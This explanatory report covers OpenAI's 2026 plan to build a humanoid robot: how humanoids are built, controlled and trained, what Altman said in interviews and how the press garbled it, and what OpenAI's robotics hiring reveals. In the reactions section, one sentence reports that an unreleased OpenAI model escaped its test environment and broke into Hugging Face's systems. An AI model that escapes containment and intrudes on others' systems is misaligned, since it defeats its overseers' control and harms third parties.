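# OpenAI's plan to build a humanoid robot

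## How humanoid robots are built, controlled and trained

OpenAI says it will build a humanoid robot, a machine with roughly human proportions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed the plan on the Sources podcast and to Fortune magazine, and expects "a cool demo in 2027" (bdnews24, *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027*, 2026).

A humanoid usually has a head, a torso, two arms, hands and legs, although some models roll on wheels. Makers choose the human form factor (overall shape and size) because doors, stairs, shelves and tools already suit human bodies. This form makes the robot harder to engineer, because a walking humanoid has to keep its balance during everything it does, while an industrial arm stands on a fixed base and cannot fall over.

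### The parts

Actuators move a robot's joints, as muscles do in a body, and each combines a motor, gearing, sensors and cooling. A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a robot can move, usually one joint axis. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (2025) describes ARTEMIS, a soccer-playing humanoid with 20 degrees of freedom: five in each leg, four in each arm and two in the neck. Its designers left out the joint that would roll the ankle sideways because weight near the foot slows the swing of the leg. Lightbot 0, the 90-centimeter humanoid in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), has up to 45 newton-meters of torque at each waist and leg joint and 15 at each arm joint. Fifteen newton-meters can hold about five kilograms at the end of a 30-centimeter lever, but some of that torque is needed to hold up the arm itself.

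A humanoid robot's two hands can have more joints than the rest of its body. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) puts high-end hands at about 20 to 22 powered degrees of freedom each, with touch sensing over the whole hand, and simpler hands for industrial picking at 6 to 12. Some hands have more joints than motors. In the open-source Aero Hand Open, seven motors pull tendons that move 16 joints, so some joints can only move together.

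A humanoid needs to sense both its surroundings and its own body. ARTEMIS has a stereo camera to perceive the field and an inertial measurement unit in its lower torso. The unit measures rotation and acceleration, which lets the robot estimate its tilt. Encoders measure the angle of each joint. The life-size Kawasaki humanoid in *TACT* (2025) also has force sensors in its feet and an electronic skin of 163 touch cells over its chest and arms. Lightbot 0 has only one depth camera, an inertial unit and joint encoders.

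A battery powers all of this, often for a short time. Berkeley Humanoid Lite, a 16-kilogram research robot 0.8 meters tall, runs for about 30 minutes, according to *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025). The two-legged entertainment robot in *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) lasts at least an hour. *Arcadian* (2026) describes an open-source humanoid for teaching and research. Its two 24-volt batteries feed a central board that supplies the computer, sensors and motors. A wireless switch lets a person cut the power to every motor at once, though a standing robot will probably fall when that happens.

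The onboard computer reads the sensors and sends commands to the actuators. It may also run the policy, the program (usually a trained neural network) that turns what a robot senses into movements. In other robots, the policy runs on a separate computer, though someone watching the robot cannot tell. In the experiments in *Being-M0.7* (2026), the policy for a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, ran on a workstation with a powerful desktop graphics card and sent commands to the robot over a network.

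### From a request to a grasp

Many recent humanoids use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. If a person asks the robot to pick up the cup on the table, the model receives an image from the camera in the robot's head, the words of the request and the current angles of the joints. It outputs a list of numbers, such as the angles that the shoulder, elbow, wrist and fingers should reach a moment later.

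A second, much simpler program then has to make the joints reach those angles. A common rule for it, proportional-derivative control, sets the torque at each joint as

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{*} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $q^{*}$ is the joint angle set by the policy, $q$ is the angle measured by the encoder, and $\dot{q}$ is the joint's speed. The first term pulls the joint toward its target, and the pull grows with the distance from it. The second term acts as a brake, so that the arm does not overshoot and swing back. The constants $k_p$ and $k_d$ set the joint's stiffness and damping. In the robot described in *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character*, electronics inside each actuator run the low-level loop and send the motor's position to the rest of the machine.

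These programs run at very different speeds. In *TACT*, the policy for handling objects produces an output 10 times a second, while the program that controls the body runs 500 times a second, so it makes 50 adjustments for each new decision about the object. Frequent adjustments are necessary because the robot's weight shifts forward as the arm reaches for the cup, and the legs and waist have to compensate before the robot tips. To make them, the body controller uses the forces under the feet, the joint angles and the tilt of the waist.

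If the cup starts to slip as the fingers close, the joint controller cannot correct the grip alone, because it only moves the fingers to the angles it was given and has no representation of the cup. The policy has to respond, and it can do so only after new sensor data shows the slip. The cup may appear lower in the next image, the pressure on the fingertips may change, or the fingers may close further than the cup's width should allow. If the policy outputs 10 commands a second, a cup that comes completely free can fall about five centimeters before the next command. If the policy works well, that command tightens the grip or lowers the hand, and the loop repeats with a new image until the cup is secure.

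Designers care about a policy's speed as well as its breadth, because a difference of five centimeters matters when a robot handles a cup. Lightbot 0 runs its walking policy 50 times a second on a small onboard computer that draws at most 25 watts. A network large enough to interpret open-ended requests generally needs more computing for each output. One solution is to divide the work. Mossalgue reports in *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software* that the American company Figure, when it announced its Helix model in February 2025, described slower processing of images and language alongside faster motor control.

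Speed alone does not tell the policy what to do about a slipping cup. It has to have learned that from somewhere.

### Where the training comes from

The most direct way to teach a robot is through teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot at a distance to record training examples. Teleoperation is also used to get work done. In *Active Stereo-Camera Outperforms Multi-Sensor Setup in ACT Imitation Learning for Humanoid Manipulation* (2026), the operator wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the scene through the robot's cameras. The cameras turned when the operator turned to look for something, so the recordings contained examples of both searching and grasping. In *HumDex* (2026), the operator wore a motion-capture suit and sensor gloves. With either setup, software has to convert the operator's pose into joint angles for a robot with different limbs and often fewer fingers, which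 engineers call retargeting.

The recordings then serve for imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy human demonstrations. In its simplest form the training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

At each moment $t$, $o_t$ is what the robot sensed, $a_t$ is the operator's command, and $\pi_\theta(o_t)$ is the command the policy would have produced. Teleoperated data is useful because the robot can execute it directly. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes it as having no embodiment gap, meaning no mismatch between the body in the recording and the body that will use it. But every hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time and an hour of a person's. Figure reported about 500 hours for Helix. When a policy learns by copying, a small error can also take the robot into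 a position that no operator recorded, where the policy has little to copy and the next error is likely to be larger. If operators discard every attempt in which the cup slipped, the policy learns nothing about recovering from a slip.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy without demonstrations, by trial and error against a score, which for walking might reward forward speed and penalize falls and wasted energy. Falling thousands of times would wreck a physical robot, so researchers usually train the policy in simulation, where a computer can run many robots at once, and then use it on the real machine, a step known as sim-to-real transfer. But simulators simplify. The simulated leg in *Arcadian*, for example, gives each joint a single number for the inertia of its motor and leaves out how the motion of one joint loads the motor of another. A policy can come to depend on such simplifications,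 and the real robot may then stumble. The survey of hands recommends backdrivable joints, which an outside push can turn against the motor, partly because they make sim-to-real transfer easier. Reinforcement learning also requires someone to write the score, which is much easier for walking forward without falling than for tidying a kitchen.

Video of people is the third source, and by far the most plentiful. It includes recordings of people cooking, folding clothes and loading shelves, and developers can collect more without a robot. But video contains no joint commands and shows forces, such as a hand's grip on a paper cup, only indirectly. Human and robot bodies also differ. Even precise motion-capture recordings of full-size people did not transfer directly to Lightbot 0 because its small motors could not reproduce the movements, so its developers had to prepare the data and stage the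 training differently. The hands survey suggests that human-like proportions and camera placement make human data easier to reuse, which gives developers a reason to choose the human form besides its ability to use doors and stairs.

Developers mix these methods. During data collection for *Being-M0.7*, an operator in virtual reality supplied motion commands, and an already trained controller moved the robot's whole body to follow them. The system recorded the commands together with the robot's camera images and joint sensor readings. The operator could concentrate on the task because the controller handled much of the detail of moving the body.

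### From intent to volume production

A robot that can pick up a cup in a laboratory is still far from one that a customer can buy. News reports often fail to distinguish five stages of development between the two.

1. A statement of intent is a company's word that it will build something. It may rest on years of work or on very little.
2. A prototype is a physical machine that works at least in part. Tesla reached this point in public in the fall of 2022, when Elon Musk introduced a working Optimus after talking about the robot for about a year, as Fortune (2022) reported.
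3. A staged demonstration shows a robot doing something that its maker chose, in a place its maker prepared. It proves that the robot did the task at least once. Unless the company says how it controlled the robot, a teleoperator may have been doing the work.
4. A pilot is a limited trial of robots at a customer's site, before ordinary commercial use. The contract can come well before the trial. Figure announced an agreement with BMW in January 2024 to put robots to work in a South Carolina car plant, and Fortune (2024) noted that it had not yet determined exactly how or when they would be used.
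5. A product made in volume comes off a production line in quantity, has a price and reaches paying customers who did not help to develop it.

A company can reach two of these points on the same day, since a prototype usually first appears in public at a staged demonstration. The order can also vary, because a maker can build a production line before its robots are very useful. Even so, knowing the differences helps a reader work out what a headline means.

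Coverage of OpenAI's plan easily blurs the differences between a demo, a prototype and a product release. Altman spoke of a demo. Ginzburg (2026), in *ChatGPT מקבל גוף*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, wrote that the company plans to present a first prototype in 2027. That would be different news, since a prototype could exist in a laboratory long before anyone outside sees it. Sergeeva's headline on the Russian business site rb.ru, *OpenAI назвала дату выпуска собственного гуманоидного робота*, announces that OpenAI has named a release date, but the article gives 2027 as the year of a first showing, which is not a release.

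OpenAI has publicly made only what Mossalgue calls a "statement of intent", referring to Altman's commitment. *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*, a humanoid.guide article citing Forbes, reports that the company has disclosed no prototype, delivery schedule, production target or manufacturing partner. OpenAI may well have machines in its laboratory that it has not shown. *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* mentions a dedicated humanoid lab that the company reportedly set up in 2025, and such a lab would normally build test hardware early.

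There is no robot to inspect, so the evidence comes from several kinds of sources. Interviews record what Altman intends. Job postings show what skills OpenAI is trying to hire, but they do not establish the size of the program or its output, as Mossalgue points out about one of them. Research papers report what a method achieved on a particular robot under stated conditions, and engineering and cost data show what any builder of a humanoid body has to pay for. Robots at work show how often a person must step in to help or correct them. This is called the intervention rate, and a polished video can easily hide it. The records of rival makers, some of which started years earlier, show how long the steps from announcement to delivery have taken.

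## What Altman said in interviews, and how it was received

Altman made his main public statements about robots between May and September 2026. Many readers first saw them in October, in articles that didn't date the interviews, and the delay has caused confusion about what he said, where he said it and how firmly.

### The statements in order

By 31 May Altman had written on X that OpenAI Robotics was hiring in hardware, systems, operations and machine learning (Ticong, 2026, *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*). He said robots would help skilled workers build infrastructure in the near term, and in the long term he imagined "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need", which The Decoder quoted in the headline of *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. Neither aim commits OpenAI to a particular shape of robot. Altman also said the team grew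 out of a research program on world simulation led by Aditya Ramesh, which took in the staff of Sora after OpenAI shut down that video app.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been more cautious that spring. In Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he explained why the company was concentrating on its GPT models and could not easily sustain a second line of work. Robotics survived a round of cuts as research rather than as a product, and the Sora research would continue in support of it. Brockman expected robotics to be "transformative" but called it "still a little bit in the research phase".

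Another remark from May gives a possible motive. Claw Times, relying on The Economic Times, reported that Altman said it would be undesirable if computers did advanced intellectual work while humans remained the physical "actuators" of AI. This report is third-hand and supports little more than the general point that Altman wanted machines to do physical work too.

The word "humanoid" became prominent in late August. *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), published in TIME on 26 August, drew on long interviews with the company's leaders. According to Mossalgue, Heath reported in the article that OpenAI would "definitely" make humanoid robots. Altman also told Heath that everyone should eventually have a personal robot.

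Altman was then the guest on the launch episode of Heath's new podcast, Sources, released on Tuesday 1 September. Heath listed robots among the topics in the *Trailer*. Asked whether OpenAI was developing humanoids or machines for data centers, Altman answered "Both", according to humanoid.guide. The same account has his fullest statement of the commitment: "We will definitely do a humanoid. We will do other form factors as well." He expected robots to work in industrial infrastructure and manufacturing before they reached homes. He defended the human shape by saying that "the world is very much designed for people".

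Altman gave the 2027 date to a different interviewer, Fortune's editor-in-chief Alyson Shontell, during an hour-long conversation in San Francisco on Friday 11 September. Fortune released the video the next day. *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* quotes him as saying, "I think we'll have a cool demo in 2027." By 13 September, iXBT's *«Мы покажем что-то впечатляющее»* (2026), whose title means "We will show something impressive", had a longer version of the remark in Russian. In that version, Altman calls the coming demonstration really excellent and says robots probably won't walk the streets for several more years.

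Altman declined to describe the robot's body, calling it "less important than really figuring out the brain that makes the robot work". By "brain" he meant the AI models that interpret the sensors and plan the movements. The October articles quote this line but don't make clear which interview it came from. John Koetsier, who covered the announcement for Forbes, had attributed the same view to Altman by 3 September in *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot*, a summary on Koetsier's own site. Altman had therefore made the argument, most likely on the podcast, before Shontell interviewed him.

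### How reliable the quotations are

Few readers can check the podcast quotations against the recording. The full conversation was advertised in the trailer as available "everywhere you can get podcasts", but the episode's page, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, offers it only to paid subscribers. The free introduction covers AI safety, OpenAI's coming Astra models and competition with Anthropic, but doesn't mention robots. The quotations "Both" and "We will definitely do a humanoid" have therefore spread through written reports. The account on humanoid.guide, for instance, lists Forbes and Gadget Review as its sources.

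These reports disagree about where the word "definitely" first appeared. Mossalgue, writing for the newsletter The Rundown, credits the TIME article, while humanoid.guide credits the podcast. Both may be right. Heath interviewed Altman for both, so Altman could have repeated the word, or Heath may have used one conversation twice. The disagreement changes the date of the commitment by six days but doesn't change its meaning.

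The Fortune quotation is in the video but not in the accompanying article. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) covers the danger of losing control of AI, regulation and when OpenAI will sell shares to the public. Fortune's newsletter of 14 September, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell* (Shontell, 2026), has the same emphasis, and it doesn't mention robots either. Still, the quotation seems sound. The business outlet RBC carried a Russian version in September and India Today carried an English one in October, and the two agree on the year, the demonstration and the slower arrival of robots on the streets.

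### Why so many accounts point to October

On 17 October the technology site Engadget published Parvez (2026), *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*. Two days later the Qatar News Agency released a similar story, which Gulf Times published as *OpenAI confirms plans to build humanoid robot* (2026), and on 20 October bdnews24 in Bangladesh, ynet in Israel and the gadget site Ubergizmo also covered it. Altman had said nothing new. Engadget's article probably prompted the others, since they followed within three days and several repeated its comparison with Tesla and the Chinese carmaker XPENG. They do not credit Engadget, so this is an inference from timing and content. Engadget's tags for the article list its intent as "Evergreen" and the source of the idea as an analysis of competitors, which fits a story that was not prompted by a new event.

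When Engadget published its article, the podcast was almost seven weeks old and the Fortune interview was five weeks old, though readers of these articles would naturally assume that Altman had just spoken.

Some details also changed in the coverage. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026) merged the two interviews into one, an appearance on "Fortune magazine's Sources podcast" with Shontell as host. Sources is Heath's podcast, and Shontell's is called Fortune 500: Titans and Disruptors of Industry. Altman had said "I think", but the article described the demonstration as "slated" for 2027 and then as "scheduled". It also mentioned "initial production units" intended for industry, although OpenAI has announced no production. Gulf Times reported that OpenAI expected to demonstrate "its technology" in 2027, which is closer to the evidence, because in the quoted sentence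 Altman promises a demo without specifying what will be in it. His next remark, about robots walking the streets, makes a humanoid the most likely reading.

### Commitments, expectations and hopes

Altman is firmer in some statements than in others, and headlines tend to omit the difference. He has made only two outright commitments, that OpenAI will build a humanoid and that it will build robots of other shapes, and he set no deadline for either. The second is consistent with OpenAI's job listing for a *Technical Program Manager, Actuators*, which mentions "a broad range of robotic form factors". OpenAI could put a wheeled machine or a fixed arm to work long before any humanoid and still be doing what he described.

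The 2027 demonstration is an expectation, qualified with "I think." The order in which robots will reach different kinds of work is also an expectation, and accounts of it vary. Altman's post on X was about helping skilled workers build infrastructure. humanoid.guide adds manufacturing, and Ginzburg writes of factories and data centers, possibly followed by private homes. Data centers would be a convenient place to begin. OpenAI plans to add a gigawatt of computing capacity every week, according to the show notes of the podcast Invest Like the Best, on which Altman was also a guest in mid-2026. OpenAI could therefore be the first customer for its own robots, though Altman has not said that it will be.

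The personal robot for everyone is a hope, with no date, no price and no description beyond "anything they need". A robot that could do that would be far more capable than one that carried cable trays at a construction site. Altman has been consistent about the idea, however, and repeated it to Heath for the August article in TIME.

Altman also reportedly expects robotics to have its "ChatGPT moment", when the public suddenly grasps what the technology can do, in two to three years. This estimate comes from *Sam Altman*, in the newsletter The AI Corner. It appears to summarize the Invest Like the Best interview, since the two share a run of topics, from the accidental origin of ChatGPT to OpenAI's coding product Codex. The interview's show notes confirm that Altman talked about robotics for about 75 seconds, but they give only a chapter title, so the estimate depends on the newsletter.

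If the figure is right, the moment would come between about mid-2028 and mid-2029, a year or two after the demonstration. The reasoning reported with it is that ChatGPT convinced people because anyone could try it. The AI Corner applies the same test to robots, so people would have to be able to give one a command themselves and see it do something hard. Watching a video would not be enough. By that standard, a staged demonstration in 2027 would fall short even if everything worked, unless OpenAI let the audience choose the tasks.

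### What OpenAI has not disclosed

Beyond these remarks OpenAI has told the public very little about the robot. Besides the missing prototype, manufacturing partner, production target and delivery date, the following were still unknown as of the October coverage:

- the design, including height, weight, hands, battery life and whether the robot walks or rolls
- what the 2027 demonstration will contain, and where and when in the year it will take place
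- the first job the robot is meant to do, and the first customer
- the price
- whether OpenAI will assemble the robot itself

Some of these gaps are normal at this stage, since a company cannot sensibly quote a price before it has settled on a design. The lack of detail about what the demonstration will contain is more telling, because nobody can judge in advance whether "cool" will mean a robot that can do a job such as wiring a server rack or one that simply waves.

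### Reactions

The reaction came mostly from technology journalists. Koetsier focused on vertical integration, in which one company makes both the robot's body and the intelligence that runs it. Koetsier argued that OpenAI's move puts pressure on the many robot makers that have relied on partnerships with AI companies or licensed their models. A maker that licenses a model from a company with its own robot is buying from a competitor. Koetsier also said OpenAI has reason to build its own robots because they can produce the large amounts of real interaction data that progress in physical AI requires. Koetsier's tone was enthusiastic ("a game-changer"), but according to the summary, there was no prototype or shipping date.

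Mossalgue, writing about data in The Rundown, was more guarded. If OpenAI owned the robots, it could collect the examples it needed for a particular training goal, revise the model and test it again on the same hardware. Mossalgue was unsure whether this would produce better robots, and pointed out that OpenAI would also become responsible for mechanical reliability, which a software company can normally leave to others. The article proposes judging any robots that OpenAI puts to work on infrastructure by which jobs they complete, how often people have to intervene, and how much useful work they do between interruptions. Altman has not yet addressed any of these measures.

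The main objection in the early coverage concerned hardware. In *OpenAI Is Building a Humanoid Robot*, an article for Gadget Review, de Boer saw actuator supply and manufacturing cost as the obstacles to getting the robot Altman envisions to buyers. The trade site humanoid.guide, which sells reports on the humanoid industry, pointed to a tension between Altman's claim that the brain is the central problem and OpenAI's heavy recruiting for actuators. The two are compatible, since a company can think the brain is harder and still need a body to train it on, but the recruiting suggests that OpenAI doesn't think it can simply buy the body.

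The September and October articles contain no new comment from a named robotics researcher, rival executive or market analyst. humanoid.guide quotes Brett Adcock, the chief executive of Figure, on the need to develop hardware and AI together, but he said that in February 2025, when Figure ended its collaboration with OpenAI. Ubergizmo mentions what "industry experts anticipate" but names none. One likely reason for the lack of expert comment is that robots were a side topic in Altman's interviews that summer. The interviews dealt largely with whether AI development should slow down and with a recent incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There was also no robot for specialists to assess.

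### How much weight Altman's word can bear

Altman's statement "We will definitely do a humanoid" is good evidence of what OpenAI intended in September 2026, because a chief executive can direct money and staff to a project and he will have to explain himself if no robot appears. It is much weaker evidence of what will happen. OpenAI closed its earlier robotics group in 2020 according to The Decoder, or in 2021 according to humanoid.guide, partly because it believed it could reach general AI faster without robots. Other robot makers have missed their target dates, including Tesla, which aimed for about 10,000 Optimus robots in 2025.

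Altman's other statements from the same months suggest reasons the plan could change. According to The AI Corner's summary of his interview on Invest Like the Best, he admitted that OpenAI had pursued too many good ideas and said it planned to refocus on cheap, abundant intelligence, leaving applications to others. Building a humanoid fits poorly with that plan, unless Altman considers robots part of OpenAI's core work. He also told Shontell that he would pause or stop AI development if safety required it. A pause could delay the robot, since its brain depends on progress in AI models.

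There is also a financial reason to treat Altman's statements with caution. He told Shontell that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until 2027, the year he gave for the demonstration, and a promising robot could make those shares more attractive. None of this means his statements are insincere, but outsiders need evidence that does not come from him. The easiest to find is whom OpenAI has been hiring.

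## What hiring, staff and partnerships show

OpenAI has had two robotics teams and has dissolved both. It dissolved the first in 2020 and for several years left robots to other companies. The second was still advertising for motor designers in late October 2026, but on 13 November *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI had split it up and moved its members into larger departments. OpenAI says this will speed up its work on robots. Its job listings and reports from people inside the company give a fairly detailed picture of what the second team was trying to build.

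### Why the first team closed

One of OpenAI's earliest goals, included in a 2016 research plan, was a robot that could do basic housework, according to Song (2026), in *OpenAI撤销成立166天的机器人团队* ("OpenAI dissolves its 166-day-old robotics team"), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba led the robotics group, which became known for a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube.

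Sources date the closure to both 2020 and 2021 because OpenAI kept the decision quiet for about nine months. A spokesperson's statement in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* dates the decision to "last October", meaning October 2020. The public learned of it in July 2021. On 23 July, VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the closure late the previous week. Zaremba had revealed it on a podcast, Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?*, when he answered a question about why he had chosen to work on robotics by saying that he had recently disbanded the team.

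Zaremba's main reason was a shortage of data. A language model starts with pre-training, in which it gains general abilities by learning to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Robotics had no comparable stock of recordings, so the group had relied on reinforcement learning and on data its own systems generated. Zaremba had come to think that pre-training raised a model's intelligence about 100 times more cheaply. He still believed in the robotics group's approach, and said he would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company. But OpenAI's aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn any task a human can, and he thought the approach lacked some components needed for that.

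The spokesperson gave a slightly different reason, saying that reinforcement learning with human feedback was producing faster progress. VentureBeat suspected that finances also played a part, since robotics needs a lot of capital and OpenAI was under growing pressure to make money.

Zaremba also said robotics might be worth another try if someone found a natural way to collect a lot of data or built a very powerful video model, which he thought would be much easier to train to handle objects. But he said that video takes far more computing than text, and that a model large enough to understand it would be hard to run in real time. OpenAI's second team began with both of his ideas, a data-collection operation and researchers who had worked on video.

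### Investments, and the break with Figure

OpenAI also invested in other companies' robots. Its Startup Fund led a $23.5 million round for 1X Technologies, a humanoid maker, in March 2023 and joined a $100 million round in January 2024, according to Sacra's *1X Technologies*. At the end of February 2024, Figure announced a partnership with OpenAI and $675 million in venture funding (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots*). OpenAI contributed to that round. It also invested in Physical Intelligence, which *OpenAI ‘considered’ building a humanoid robot* describes as a "general purpose AI" firm.

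In a job listing that has since closed, OpenAI advertised for a *Research Engineer, Robotics* to train models for "our partners' robots". The partners would build the robots and OpenAI would supply the models, so OpenAI would not need to design motors itself.

The first sign of a change came on 24 December 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI staff had discussed developing their own humanoid robot, citing two people with direct knowledge of the talks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI has considered developing a humanoid robot* (2024) noted that little else was known about the robot, including when it might appear and what it would be for.

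Six weeks later, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced the end of the partnership with OpenAI and explained why on X. He wrote that language models were "getting smarter yet more commoditized" and had become the smallest part of Figure's problem. The harder part, he said, was designing AI models that could control a robot at a high rate. According to The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (2025), he said that Figure built its models entirely in-house and that outside AI partnerships had become "ultimately irrelevant to our success".

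Other accounts are less clear about who ended the partnership. Zhong (2026) writes in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* ("OpenAI reorganizes and disbands its robotics team") that the two sides ended it together. But Zhong's article is a Chinese summary of Shao's, and Shao wrote only that the partnership ended when Figure said it would develop its own robot AI. Zhong's version may just be a loose paraphrase. Adcock's announcement is better evidence of who ended it.

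Adcock's statement is weaker evidence for why the two companies split. He was speaking for one side, and his explanation makes Figure look good. It also leaves out that OpenAI was becoming a competitor. The Decoder dates the rebuilding of OpenAI's robotics team to January 2025, a month before the split, and the team's first job ads were for work on robot bodies. The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* lists an engineer for sensors, another for gearboxes and motors, and a program manager. Whatever Figure thought of language models, it had good reason to stop sharing its work with a company that was hiring for those jobs.

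### The second team

Writers give different starting dates for the new team because it took shape in stages. Shao says OpenAI rebuilt it in 2024, the year of the Figure deal. The Decoder gives January 2025, which fits the start of hardware hiring. Song counts 166 days from 31 May 2026, when Altman announced OpenAI Robotics on X, to the team's dissolution, but the team was much older than that.

By the time of Altman's post, the team had been running a lab for more than a year. Business Insider's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*, based on accounts from insiders, describes a humanoid robotics lab that opened in San Francisco in February 2025. By January 2026, according to the article, the lab had more than quadrupled in size. About 100 data collectors worked there, and OpenAI planned a second lab in Richmond, California. OpenAI declined to comment.

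The staff of this humanoid lab were training a robotic arm to do household tasks. An arm on a stand is a sensible place to start, since much of what it learns about handling objects could carry over to a humanoid. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) adds that its sources considered the hardware work exploratory and not central to OpenAI's mission. Altman said "definitely" seven months later, so either the project had become more important by then or the sources had underestimated it.

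Aditya Ramesh led the team, which had grown out of his research on world simulation. *OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K* (Cross, 2026) describes him as the engineer behind the image generator DALL-E and a contributor to Sora. A world simulator is a model that predicts what will happen next in a scene, much as a language model predicts the next word. To generate a convincing video of a falling cup, a model like Sora has to represent something about how cups fall, and a robot could use the same knowledge to plan a movement. This approach was close to the video-based one that Zaremba had described in 2021.

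### What the listings ask for

The number of robotics openings at OpenAI rose and fell, though journalists, who watched it closely, tended to report a steady rise. Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI robotics hiring expands, raising stakes for humanoids* gave 11 in the early summer of 2026. OpenAI's own list had 23 in mid-August, and Forbes found 19 in early September, as humanoid.guide reported. By 19 September, a search for "robotics" on OpenAI's site produced 27, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队* (2026) ("OpenAI rebuilds its robotics team"). In mid-November, an OpenAI engineer, David Schnurr, put the number at 15, which Zhong compared with more than 800 openings across the company.

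These counts are a poor measure of the team's size. They cover different jobs, since the August list includes a commercial lawyer in the legal department, while Forbes counted robotics positions in San Francisco. A list of openings can also shrink either because the team has hired people or because managers have cut the budget.

Ten of the 23 openings in August were for engineers and technicians who work on robot hardware, three of them on actuators. Six were for software and machine learning, three for running data collection, and two for purchasing and stock. The remaining two were for a lawyer and a safety engineer. By September, Forbes had found four actuator roles and one for a program manager to coordinate the work.

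OpenAI's *Actuator Design Engineer* (2026) describes a job developing "custom electromechanical actuators" from first concept to tested prototype. The engineer is responsible for the whole actuator and works with manufacturing partners on production-ready designs. OpenAI posted the job on 28 May 2026, three days before Altman's announcement, with a salary of $342,000 to $445,000, according to the copy on the jobs board of the investor Khosla Ventures.

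The person hired through OpenAI's listing *Mechanical Design Engineer, Motor Design & Prototyping* would design the stator and rotor, the fixed and turning parts of an electric motor, including the thin metal sheets in their cores and the bobbins that hold the wire. The job also includes building the motors by hand, finding out why some fail, and writing instructions that let technicians repeat the good ones. Buying motors would be far quicker, so a company that builds its own has probably concluded that it cannot buy what it wants, or that it wants to control the design for the long term.

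OpenAI was also setting up a lab to test its actuators. A dynamometer is a rig in which a second motor pushes against an actuator while instruments record its torque, speed, efficiency and temperature. Two job listings describe work on this equipment. *Electrical Engineer, Actuator test infrastructure* covers the rig's power supply, wiring and emergency stops, and *Mechanical Engineer, Dynamometer and Actuator Testing Infrastructure* covers its stands and couplings. The first mentions "a growing dyno lab", so some of the equipment was probably already in place. Long runs on such a rig show how an actuator wears out, which matters much more for a robot that has to work every day than for a short demonstration.

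Firmware is the software stored in a device's own electronics. In a robot, it typically reads the sensors in each joint and controls the current to the motor, so the firmware engineer's work has to fit the actuator closely. OpenAI's listing for an actuator program manager includes coordinating firmware with motors, gears and sensors among the main duties. OpenAI's *Control Systems Software Engineer, Robotics* would design and tune the software that controls the whole robot's movement. OpenAI calls this a "foundational role", which suggests that much of the control software did not yet exist. Huxiu infers from these jobs that a large model will do the planning while a faster system handles the motion. This inference is reasonable because the arrangement is common.

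Of the roles, technical commodity manager, who would buy precision-machined parts, gears and electrical components, most encourages talk of mass production. Huxiu quotes a line from the listing, "We're a growing hardware company", and takes the job to mean that OpenAI is moving from research toward launching a product and manufacturing it at scale. But a laboratory that builds a few dozen prototypes also needs someone to buy gears. Custom gears can take months to arrive, and a missing part can delay a prototype as well as a production line.

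Of OpenAI's job listings, those for data collection come closest to describing something that already exists. *Field Engineer*, which was still open at the end of October, refers to "a large, live operational environment" with many robotic workcells, the stations where robots and their operators do their tasks. The engineer would keep these running five days a week, diagnose failures and look for faults that recur across the fleet. *Operations Program Manager* covers staffing, bottlenecks and the comfort of the operators, and *Robotics Software Engineer* covers software for collecting data on several kinds of robot hardware. Together with the 100 data collectors reported by Business Insider, these listings are good evidence that OpenAI was gathering robot data on a substantial scale, which would help with the data shortage that ended the first team. It is not known how useful the data is,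 and the workcells do not necessarily contain humanoids.

Cross noticed that the best-paid opening, at up to $500,000, was for a machine learning engineer to build data systems for robot training. He concluded that OpenAI was spending the most on its data problem, but pay is a doubtful guide to priorities because AI companies compete fiercely for machine learning engineers. One salary also doesn't show how many people OpenAI hired or what it spent on machine tools.

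Two other jobs concern a finished robot. OpenAI's *Lead Industrial Designer, Robotics* would shape the look and feel of "our robotic products", and its *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics* would set the safety strategy for them. The August list also included a mechanical engineer for soft goods, which usually means fabric and padding. A robot that works close to people might well have a soft covering, but a gripper or an operator's glove might also use soft materials.

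### How far the inference goes

The listings are strong evidence that by mid-2026 OpenAI had chosen to design its own robot hardware. As humanoid.guide argues, the actuator work seems to go deeper than a company would need if it only wanted to put its model into someone else's robot. An earlier listing concerned partners' robots, while the newer ones seek specialists in gears, magnetic design and heat, whom OpenAI would be unlikely to advertise for just for show.

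They are much weaker evidence for a humanoid in particular, since robots of other shapes need actuators too. The main evidence for a humanoid is still what Altman has said, supported by the reports about the lab.

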